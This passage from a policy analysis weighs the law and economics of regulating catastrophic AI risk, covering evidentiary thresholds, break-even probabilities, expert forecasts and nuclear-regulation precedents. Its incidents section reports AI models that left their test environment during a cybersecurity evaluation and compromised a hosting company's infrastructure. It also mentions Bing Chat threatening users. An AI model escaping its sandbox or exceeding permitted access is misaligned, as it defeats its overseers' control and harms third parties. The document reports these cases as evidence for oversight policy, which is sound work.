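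The Council renumbered this provision in 2020 and repealed it in 2025, along with the rest of its environmental-review regulations. The Act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, and agencies have their own procedures for doing so. *New York v. NRC* also survives the repeal, because the court relied on older decisions that risk includes both probability and consequences. Midpage's *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* lists several of these decisions. But no regulation now requires every agency to consider unlikely catastrophes in its reviews, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how extensive such reviews must be.

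None of this would apply directly to a private company that releases a model, because the Act covers only federal actions. The repealed regulation is still a useful starting point for an AI statute, because it gave officials a way to take an unmeasured risk of catastrophe seriously without accepting every catastrophe someone could imagine. But it governed only what an agency had to study, and Congress might reasonably require more evidence before letting an agency delay a product.

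### What the evidence about AI could prove

Capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, would probably be the core of an agency's case. They can show, for example, that a model finds security flaws better than most human experts. To establish a risk of catastrophe, the agency must also show that someone might misuse the skill, that safeguards might fail and that the damage could be very large. OSHA had a similar difficulty with benzene, because it knew that heavy exposure was dangerous but had to infer the effects of light exposure.

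That inference is difficult with AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that standardised tests are often poor guides to real-world effects. It cites a study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected general capability. Under the Benzene standard, an agency would have to defend each step from test score to catastrophe, though it could choose cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support. Under *Ethyl*, the agency could infer danger from a trend of rising scores across successive models.

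Incidents provide evidence from outside the laboratory. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident caused no physical damage. Representative Erin Houchin cited it that week as the kind of event that should not stay secret, in a press release from Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. The release announced a bill that would require incident reports and independent audits.

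A critic could no longer say that developers' loss of control over a model is purely hypothetical or harms nobody else. This would help an agency a good deal under *Ethyl*, where a real but limited event can support a projection of something worse. It would help less under the Benzene standard, because one incident is weak evidence of how often such events happen, and even weaker evidence of how often one would kill many people or cause $1 billion in damage.

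An agency would also struggle to count incidents. LawAI finds that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines four categories of reportable incident, three of which apply only after physical harm has occurred. Developers will often have no duty to report a model that escapes its controls and carries out a cyberattack. In Europe, OpenAI told regulators about the Hugging Face incident but not about at least one earlier incident, perhaps because the legal definition is unclear. A short list of known incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they would be especially useful for estimating a catastrophe's probability, but a law that requires reporting only after serious harm leaves them out. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to SB 53, including a wider definition of reportable incidents.

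Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gaps. In *Reserve Mining*, the main court-appointed expert testified that he could not conclude from the scientific evidence whether the water was a public health hazard, but as a physician he thought the fibres should not be in it. The judges accepted this as a reasonable medical concern. An AI researcher might similarly decline to estimate the chance of a catastrophe but still advise testing models before release. That advice could support a finding of danger under a statute like the one in *Ethyl*, especially alongside evidence from tests and incidents.

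To meet the Benzene standard, an agency must show that a significant risk is more likely than not, which it can hardly do without some estimate of the risk's size. Experts' forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely, and some experts reject such forecasting altogether. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists quoted by Casper and colleagues, argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Justice Stevens did not require scientists to agree, so their dissent alone would not defeat a finding, but the agency would need to explain why it trusted the other experts. This would probably be easiest for cyberattacks, because tests measure something close to the harmful act and incidents have already occurred, and hardest for an AI system permanently escaping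 human control.

### How much evidence to demand before acting

To enact the testing rule, Congress would have to choose the threshold. The debate over "evidence-based AI policy" is largely about that choice. Several members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, opposed SB 1047, a 2024 state bill on catastrophic AI risk, saying there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that year that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

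Others ask for evidence of *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand marginal risk. This is the right thing to measure, because restricting a model prevents little harm if a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine. In the decision rule, *p* should therefore include only the danger that the regulated models add. It is harder to decide what the law should allow while nobody has measured that danger.

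*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), assessed the marginal risks and benefits of publishing a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and act if the risks became serious enough. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report. His AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to publish weights, but also called for federal evaluation of frontier models' national security risks.

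The NTIA's approach is sensible if someone gathers the evidence and the government can still act once it has that evidence. Open weights make the second condition harder to meet, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Casper and colleagues doubt that the evidence will emerge without regulation. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a good record can precede a disaster, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after nine successful flights. Demanding proof first can therefore delay the rules that would produce it. Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should start with rules that help people find and study AI risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

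They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". They add that the Bommasani article did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. This is a reason to check the article's claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false. The tobacco comparison is weaker than it sounds, because by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The industry was resisting evidence that existed, whereas much of the evidence about AI catastrophes is missing.

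Supporters of a high standard can also reply that ignorance about a technology's risks is a poor reason to regulate it, because the same reason would apply to every new technology. Rules for gathering evidence cost money, and government research or voluntary testing might produce some of the same information. And if several years of tests found nothing alarming, officials might call for more tests instead of ending the programme.

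The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors reserved their high standard for highly committal policies, and they too called for evaluation and incident reporting. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence, but a year later he signed SB 53, which is mainly about transparency and reporting. Most of the remaining disagreement is over measures that both gather evidence and restrict developers, such as the testing rule, which requires tests and can delay a release.

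Congress could let an AI agency require tests once it had credible evidence of a dangerous capability, but let it delay a release only after finding a significant risk. The Benzene opinion offers a partial precedent, because Stevens said that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests even for workers exposed to less than a properly set limit. The results would show whether the limit was too lax and give the agency grounds to tighten it. But he was describing an agency that had already proved a significant risk at some higher level of exposure, so an AI agency could not rely on his opinion to order tests without any finding. To prevent endless testing, the duty to test could expire after a few years unless the results supported a new finding.

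## Weighing costs and benefits when the probability is disputed

After making its threshold finding, an agency usually still has to show that its rule is worth the cost. Executive Order 12866 requires this of most agencies, and White House reviewers judge the analysis against Circular A-4, a guide from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Biden administration rewrote the circular in November 2023. In the January 2025 order that introduced the ten-for-one requirement, the White House (2025) told the budget director to revoke the new version and reinstate the September 2003 one. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so reviewers would assess the testing rule under guidance more than 20 years old.

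The 2003 circular has no special method for catastrophes. Agencies should generally assume that society is risk neutral, so a 1-in-100 chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as 100 certain deaths. For a rule with effects of $1 billion a year or more, they should also attach probabilities to the main uncertainties. But if the science is too unsettled for probabilities, an agency may present several scenarios without saying how likely each one is. If it can't put a value on a benefit, it can use *break-even analysis*, which means working out how likely or how large a harm must be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs.

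### From the baseline to a net benefit

The analysis starts from a *baseline*, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. Some developers already test their models and let outsiders examine them, partly under the voluntary arrangements of 2026. Kolt's point about social costs suggests that developers would test too little if left alone, but not that they would skip testing. If they would run half the required tests anyway, the agency can leave out the cost of that half, but it must also leave out the resulting reduction in danger. The testing rule's two figures, a cost of $200 million a year and a one-fifth reduction in the danger, are both changes from the baseline.

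The delay caused by testing may cost more than the tests, because users go without a model's benefits in the meantime. Suppose new frontier models add $100 billion a year in value and testing delays them by a week. The loss is then about $2 billion a year, ten times what the tests cost.

The rule's benefit is the harm it prevents, *p* × *r* × *L*. An agency can estimate the loss *L* by describing a scenario, such as a cyberattack on hospitals, and adding up the deaths and damage. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would probably give agencies better estimates of *L*. It would help less with estimating *p*, because an insurer can work out what an attack would cost without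 knowing how likely it is.

To compare deaths with dollars, agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive largely from wages. If workers want an extra $1,300 a year to take a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death, 10,000 such workers together receive $13 million for one expected death. US agencies have recently used values around $13 million. The number describes how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

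Agencies also *discount* later effects, counting a future benefit as worth less than the same benefit today. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the 2003 circular uses rates of 3 and 7 percent, whereas the 2023 version dropped the 7 percent rate and started at 2 percent, falling to 1.1 percent for effects after 2163. A death a century from now counts as about one seventh of a death today at 2 percent, one nineteenth at 3 percent and less than one eight-hundredth at 7 percent. The choice of rate matters less for the testing rule, because the tests would mostly guard against harm soon after release. If a test this year prevented a catastrophe ten years later, discounting would cut the benefit by about a quarter at 3 percent and by half at 7 percent.

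For most uncertain inputs, an agency can try a high and a low value and see whether the answer changes. For the probability of an AI catastrophe, the high and low values are so far apart that it makes more sense to solve for *p*, the probability at which a rule's expected benefits equal its costs.

### The break-even probability

Setting the benefit equal to the cost and rearranging gives

*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*).

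Suppose there is at most one catastrophe a year and it kills 10,000 people. If each death is valued at $13 million, the loss is $130 billion. The testing rule reduces the risk by a fifth, so it would be worth $26 billion a year if the catastrophe were certain without it. The rule costs $200 million, which is 1/130 of that, so its expected benefit at least equals its cost if the yearly chance of catastrophe without the rule is at least 1 in 130.

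| Deaths in the event | Value at $13 million each | Break-even yearly chance, tests only ($200 million) | Break-even yearly chance with $2 billion of delay costs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $650 million | None: the rule fails even if the event is certain | None |
| 10,000 | $130 billion | 1 in 130 | 1 in 12 |
| 100,000 | $1.3 trillion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 120 |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1,200 |

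California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe at roughly fifty deaths. If such an event happened every year, preventing a fifth of them would be worth $130 million, which is less than the tests cost. An event that did $1 billion in damage and killed nobody would have to happen every year for the rule to break even. A developer could therefore concede that events meeting the legal definition are likely and still argue that the rule's costs exceed its benefits. The agency would have to base its case on much larger events.

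The delay costs make the rule eleven times as expensive, so the catastrophe has to be eleven times as likely to justify it. Whether testing delays a release by a week or hardly at all can therefore matter as much as whether the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,100. The question about delay should also be much easier to settle, because an agency could measure the delays.

### What the forecasts add

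Agencies have used break-even analysis for terrorism and other rare dangers, but it helps only if someone can judge whether the real probability is above or below the break-even point. Published forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to use for this because they use different time spans and definitions of harm.

Some surveys don't ask for a probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That figure is the share of researchers who think such a catastrophe could happen, so an agency can't use it as the probability in the formula.

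In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the median researcher, when asked about the next 100 years, gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year. But the value of a statistical life covers only deaths, so it leaves out the possibility that humanity loses control of its future without anyone dying.

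The Forecasting Research Institute used a definition that suits the formula better. In a 2022 tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), it asked participants for the chance that AI would kill at least 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median AI expert said 12 percent. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of accurate predictions, said about 2 percent. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these estimates imply yearly chances of roughly 1 in 600 and 1 in 3,600.

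The death of a tenth of Americans would mean 34 million deaths. The testing rule would then break even at about 1 in 440,000 a year, or 1 in 40,000 with the delay costs, so it passes easily on either group's forecast. Those deaths are valued at $442 trillion, which looks absurd because it is well over ten times what the country produces in a year, but nobody would have to pay that sum. On the superforecasters' estimate, the rule would lower each American's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 180,000, which is worth $72 at the usual rate. Both the reduction and its value are ordinary, and the total for 340 million people is about $24 billion.

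In a 2025 study by the same institute, biosecurity experts estimated the yearly chance of a smaller harm, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Tests that year suggested that one model already could. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is about 1 in 80, and the testing rule passes at that level even with the delay costs.

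That result counts deaths worldwide, but under the 2003 circular, an agency should focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. If Americans died in proportion to their share of the world's population, about 4,000 of the 100,000 deaths would be American. The break-even chance for the tests alone would then be about 1 in 50, so the rule would fail on the same forecast.

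All these forecasts predate the models of 2026. Dividing a century's risk evenly among its years is also misleading if the danger depends on capabilities that arrive at a particular time. If most of the risk fell in one decade, the yearly risk during that decade would be several times higher than the average, and a rule that lasted only for that decade would have much larger benefits relative to its costs.

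### When the expected loss has no limit

Each calculation so far has used a single size of catastrophe. A full analysis would multiply the probability of each possible size by its loss and add up the results, but that sum may not converge.

Statisticians call a distribution *fat-tailed* when the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 yearly chance of losing $1 billion, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it a tenth as likely. The $1 billion loss adds $10 million to the expected yearly loss. The $10 billion loss, at 1 in 1,000, adds another $10 million, as does each further tenfold increase, so the total keeps growing as larger losses are included. If each tenfold increase instead made the loss a hundredth as likely, the $10 billion loss would add $1 million, the $100 billion loss would add $100,000, and so on, and the total would level off at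 about $11 million.

Weitzman (2009), in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change*, argued that ignorance alone can produce a tail fat enough to cause this problem. Suppose people's consumption at some future date is *e*^*y* times today's, where *y* is its growth between now and then. An extra dollar is worth more to people who are poorer, and economists often assume that at that date it is worth *e*^(−η*y*) times as much as it is today, where η is a positive number. If consumption collapses, *y* is a large negative number, −*x*, and an extra dollar is worth *e*^(η*x*) times as much as it is today.

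To decide how much to set aside for that future, an analyst averages *e*^(η*x*) over all possible outcomes. If *y* follows a bell curve with a known spread, the average is finite, because as *x* grows, the probability of a collapse falls faster than the value of a dollar rises. But an analyst has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and must allow for the chance that it is much larger than the estimate. This gives the distribution a tail that falls only as a power of *x*, such as 1/*x*^10. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem. Taken literally, this *dismal theorem* means that society should give up almost everything it has now to guarantee a little more in the worst case.

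Weitzman concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is less useful for catastrophic risks whose probability is deeply uncertain, because the result depends on how the analyst limits the worst case, and the analyst can't set that limit confidently from prior knowledge.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special assumptions. The theorem assumes that the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, which implies that people would pay anything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin. But people cross busy roads and take dangerous jobs for modest rewards. Once the analyst puts a ceiling on the loss, the result is no longer infinite. Nordhaus also objected that the argument would apply to asteroids, engineered viruses and many other remote dangers, and society can't spend without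 limit on all of them. Robert Pindyck of MIT added in a 2011 symposium that, with such a ceiling, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one.

Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). At the symposium he sensibly retreated, writing that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011). Nordhaus was right that the infinite result comes from the formula, but the ceiling that removes it is also an assumption, and the answer still depends heavily on where the analyst sets the ceiling.

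The value of a statistical life, about $13 million, limits the loss a US agency can count. If everyone in the country died, the loss would be 340 million times that, or $4.4 quadrillion. The testing rule would then break even at an annual probability of about 1 in 4.4 million, or 1 in 400,000 if delay costs are included. The expected loss is finite, but almost any nonzero forecast of extinction would justify the rule.

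Sceptics distrust a method that gives this result. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, tells policymakers to think about trade-offs and avoid "Pascal's mugging". In that thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens an astronomically large harm if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, he can name a harm large enough to make handing over the wallet look rational. The objection is a good one when the only basis for the probability is that the harm is hard to rule out. It has less force against the tournament forecasts. The superforecasters' median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is small but far from astronomically small. A stronger objection would be that the forecasters have no sound basis for the number.

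### How much ordinary analysis would already support

People who worry about extinction often argue from the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would require people alive today to make enormous sacrifices to lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, and that democratic governments can't base policy on that. They also think governments don't need the argument, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that they should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

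A measure that lowered the chance of everyone in the United States dying by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 lives in expectation. At $13 million each, those lives are worth $4.4 trillion, without counting anyone abroad or not yet born. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, a summary of the chapter, adds that a commitment to this kind of policy would leave both the present generation and the long-term future much better off than the status quo. The argument is especially convenient for an American agency because the people counted are the ones the 2003 circular covers. But the calculation gives only the value of lowering the risk, and someone still has to show that a particular measure would lower it.

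In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts, he writes, think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. He then values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. He calculates that if the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be worthwhile, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

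The Covid comparison is rough because the lost output was only partly a policy choice. Much of it came from people who chose to stay at home. Still, the comparison doesn't obviously exaggerate what society would pay. Four percent of GDP was about $850 billion, and a 0.3 percent risk meant about a million American deaths, so the country gave up less than $1 million per life at risk.

Simple multiplication also stops working at this scale, because people can't pay more than they have. Jones therefore built a model in which spending on reducing the risk leaves people less to consume. In most of the cases Jones tried, it was worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. Some cases gave much higher figures, several of which Klement reports in *Preventing the terminator scenario*. With half the original risk over ten years, the recommended spending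 is 8.3 percent of GDP. It is 5.9 percent if the measures remove 20 percent of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 percent if people also value later generations.

One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, more than a thousand times the cost of the tests. But Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk at some rate. A critic of the testing rule may well accept his figure for the risk and deny that tests would reduce it, so the comparison alone does not show that the rule is worth its cost.

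In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much existential risk people should accept for unusually fast economic growth. A summary of *The AI Dilemma* for non-economists extends that work by allowing for growth without advanced AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting high risk. Likewise, when an agency estimates the benefits lost through the testing rule's delays, it should count only those that people couldn't have got from models already on sale.

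### The case that regulation fails the test

John McGinnis, a law professor, draws the opposite conclusion in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). He sees an overwhelming case against regulating AI for existential risk now. He thinks the risks are neither imminent nor probable, which in the formula means a low *p*. He argues that regulators couldn't tell which lines of research create the threat, so they would hold back useful work (a high *C*) without reliably stopping dangerous work (a low *r*). National rules might also leave democracies weaker than rogue states, and an international agreement wouldn't solve this because nobody could verify compliance. He would rather subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, which he thinks would also build up knowledge of the dangers.

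In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin accept cost-benefit analysis as a starting point and argue that an accurate one has to include the risk of mass calamity that many experts have identified. They also point out that AI's future benefits are as uncertain as its harms. A sceptic who dismisses a speculative catastrophe should therefore not count speculative cures and growth at full value. Because few rules for AI as a technology exist, Arbel, Tokson and Lin think there is plenty of room for regulation that falls well short of a ban, and they think governments could relax it in an emergency.

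That is a fair reply to anyone who treats only the harms as speculative, but it doesn't show which side is larger. Arbel and colleagues justify regulation under uncertainty partly by giving priority to avoiding the worst outcome, which is a precautionary principle and goes beyond cost-benefit analysis. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, makes a simpler case. He imagines government scientists telling an agency's head that a new technology carries a substantial risk of enormous harm, but that they can't quantify it. He thinks policymakers should address such a risk now. Most people would probably agree, but the example assumes the scientists have established a substantial risk, and McGinnis denies that anyone has.

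His claim that the risks are improbable is the weakest part of his argument. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a 1 in 13,000 chance per year is enough to justify the cost of the tests, and an event can be improbable and still be likelier than that. His claim that regulators can't identify dangerous research is also less of a problem for the testing rule. Testers would examine finished models for dangerous abilities, so they wouldn't need to identify dangerous research in advance. By 2026, testers could assess models' cyberattack abilities fairly well.

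The international point is harder to answer. Suppose half the danger to Americans comes from models that foreign developers build and release outside American control. A rule that removed a fifth of the domestic danger would then remove only a tenth of the total, and the break-even chance for a catastrophe with 10,000 deaths would double to 1 in 65. If the rule also helped less careful foreign developers take the lead, *r* could fall to zero or below, in which case no value of *p* could justify the rule.

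McGinnis's preference for building knowledge has support from people who take the danger more seriously. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They think some measures would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Such measures would pass a cost-benefit test even at a very low *p*, because *C* would be small. The break-even figures for the testing rule leave out the value of what officials would learn from the results. That value could be considerable if the results led officials to drop an unnecessary rule or strengthen a weak one.

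### Where the inputs decide

The dispute over probability matters less for the largest catastrophes than the range of forecasts suggests. If AI might kill a tenth of the population, the rule's benefits exceed its costs, including those of delay, even at the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 3,600. That would still be true if the tests removed only 2 percent of the danger instead of 20. An agency that relied on this scenario could stop arguing about *p* and focus on showing that testing before release would prevent at least a small share of such catastrophes, though at present it would have little direct evidence for that either.

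For events that kill thousands or tens of thousands, an analyst can get almost any answer with defensible inputs. With a 1-in-100 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths, for example, the rule passes if the analyst counts only the cost of the tests, but fails if testing also delays releases by a week. It also fails if discounting removes a quarter of the benefit, or if half the danger comes from abroad. Officials who want a particular result can make these choices quietly, without misstating a fact. They can also leave out a benefit entirely. In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, Farber (2026) accuses the Trump administration's agencies of doing this when they repeal rules, saying that they seem blind to key benefits of those rules.

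A break-even table makes such choices easier to spot than a single net-benefit figure does, provided the agency also publishes its inputs. A developer who expects the delay to last a month, or a safety group that wants foreign deaths counted, can then change that input and see whether the rule still passes the cost-benefit test.

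## How agencies have regulated rare disasters

American agencies wrote rules against disasters of disputed probability long before anyone proposed such a rule for AI. Regulators of nuclear power, airport security, chemical safety and finance have all had to decide how much to spend on preventing events that might never happen. They worked under different statutes and had very different amounts of evidence about *p*, the probability of disaster.

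### Nuclear power: adequate protection first, cost afterwards

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to make sure that reactors provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, and allows it to order further measures that reduce danger. Because engineers keep improving safety equipment, the NRC often has to decide whether an existing plant must install something new, a change known as a *backfit*. The backfit rule, which dates from 1970, governs when the NRC may demand such changes. In 1985 the NRC revised the rule to require that a backfit substantially increase protection and that the increase justify the cost.

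The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Act never allowed the NRC to consider cost. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument but still struck down the rule. Judge Mikva read the Act as creating two levels of safety. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it on every plant, without considering cost in either step. It may also order safety measures beyond adequate protection, and for those it may weigh costs as strictly as it likes. The 1985 rule was unlawful because the NRC planned to consider costs when deciding whether to tighten the adequate-protection standard itself.

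The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988. The new version, as the NRC summarised it, keeps cost out of any decision "ensuring, defining, or redefining adequate protection". The D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), according to ELR's summary of the case.

Under a similar AI statute, if the agency found that the public lacked adequate protection without independent tests, it could ignore the testing rule's costs of $200 million for the tests and possibly $2 billion for delay. If the tests only improved on protection that was already adequate, the agency would have to justify the whole $2.2 billion. Developers and safety groups would therefore fight over what "adequate" means. Mikva said it does not mean zero risk, but he left the NRC to decide how much risk the standard allows.

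The NRC partly answered that question in 1986 by setting two *quantitative safety goals*. For an average person living near a reactor, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of the risk from all other accidents. For people in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than a thousandth of the cancer risk from all other causes. These goals came to annual risks of roughly 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. Engineers usually work with a simpler target derived from them, a chance of core damage of no more than about 1 in 10,000 a year. The goals aren't legal limits, but staff use them to help judge whether a backfit would increase safety substantially.

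These goals, like the examples in the Benzene case, concern the risk to one person, so they are poorly suited to AI catastrophes. Even a 1-in-100 annual chance of an event that killed 10,000 Americans would meet the first goal, so an AI agency would also need a goal that accounts for the size of the event.

It would also struggle to show whether a model met any such goal. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident they have never seen by splitting it into steps. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and its operators then fail to restore cooling 1 time in 10. The chance of a meltdown by this route is 1 in 200,000 a year. Decades of records from many plants support the numbers for power cuts and generators.

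Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures understates the risk when one cause can produce several of them. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami it set off flooded nearly all the backup generators. Treating the two failures as independent would have made that combination look almost impossible.

An analyst could draw a similar chain for AI, in which someone seeks help with a weapon, the model's safeguards fail, and the attack succeeds. Testers can measure how often safeguards fail against known tricks, but the other steps have no comparable records. A trick that defeats one safeguard may also defeat the others.

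### Filtered vents after Fukushima

Thirty-one American reactors had the same general type of containment, the sealed structure around a reactor, as the damaged reactors at Fukushima. These containments are small, so pressure builds up quickly in an accident, and operators may have to release gas to keep the containment from bursting. In March 2012 the NRC ordered reliable vents for this purpose, and its staff then considered two upgrades. One was a stronger vent that would still work after the core had melted, and the other added a filter to catch radioactive material.

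In the NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, the staff multiplied the yearly chance of a severe accident by the harm each upgrade would avoid, and added up the result over the 25 years that an average plant had left on its licence. They used an accident rate of 1 in 50,000 per reactor per year, then repeated the calculation with a rate ten times higher. The figures are for one reactor:

| | Stronger vent, no filter | Filtered vent |
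|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
| Benefit if the yearly accident rate is 1 in 50,000 | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
| Benefit if the rate is 1 in 5,000 | $7.8 million | $13.4 million |

The filter cost twelve times as much as its quantified benefits, and its cost still exceeded them at the higher accident rate. For the filter to break even, severe accidents would have had to happen about once every 4,000 years of a reactor's operation.

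The result also depended on how bad an accident would be. In one of the staff's main scenarios, damage to property outside the plant came to $850 million. In a deliberately pessimistic simulation, total economic costs reached $33 billion. Avoiding those costs was worth $11.6 million per reactor at the original accident rate. If the NRC also doubled the value it placed on avoided radiation, as it was considering, the filter's benefits in that simulation would come to about $17.7 million, slightly more than its cost.

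The staff recommended filters as a cost-justified improvement, relying partly on benefits they had not put into dollars. An earlier study of one plant of this type had found that if the core melted, the containment had about a 75 percent chance of failing. A filter would also reduce the need for evacuations, and most countries with these reactors had already required filters or planned to. The staff could have argued that filters were necessary for adequate protection, which would have made the cost irrelevant. They chose not to, noting that the NRC should make such a finding independently of cost, instead of using it to justify a measure whose costs exceed its benefits.

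The commissioners were wary of this reasoning. While considering the proposal, they asked NRC staff to list earlier backfits that had relied on qualitative factors when the quantitative analysis did not justify them. In March 2013 a majority rejected the filter order, according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear (2014), which accused the agency of shielding a struggling industry. The commissioners instead ordered the stronger vents and sent filtering to a longer rulemaking, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *More Pressure Venting Improvements to Be Required for Some Nuclear Plants* (2013). In 2015 they ended that rulemaking without requiring filters.

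The stronger vents had also failed the cost-benefit test on the staff's main estimate, by about $1.25 million per reactor. But they passed easily at the higher accident rate, so doubt about the rate could justify them. The filter fell short by $14.8 million. Whatever else influenced the commissioners, treating the two differently was a sensible way to use unquantified benefits. Such benefits can make up for a modest shortfall, but an agency that uses them to cover one twelve times as large is no longer really weighing costs.

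### The nuclear overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost. He ordered the agency to revise all its regulations within 18 months and to adopt thresholds that keep safety assessments focused on "credible, realistic risks". By March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 completed or planned rulemakings.

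In July 2026, the NRC published the main proposal on accident risk, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. New guidance under the proposal would sort possible accidents largely by how often the events that start them are likely to happen. Designers would analyse the more frequent ones conservatively and could treat rarer ones more lightly. They could drop some events as "non-credible", but not those that existing regulations specifically address. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

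A companion proposal would remove the principle that plants should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" but leave the dose limits unchanged, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). In August, the magazine's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the final reactor rule was due in December.

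A smaller change, already final, lets companies that apply for a commercial reactor licence rely on analyses and test data from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department authorised (Patel 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). AI developers might want similar credit for government tests they have already passed under the voluntary framework.

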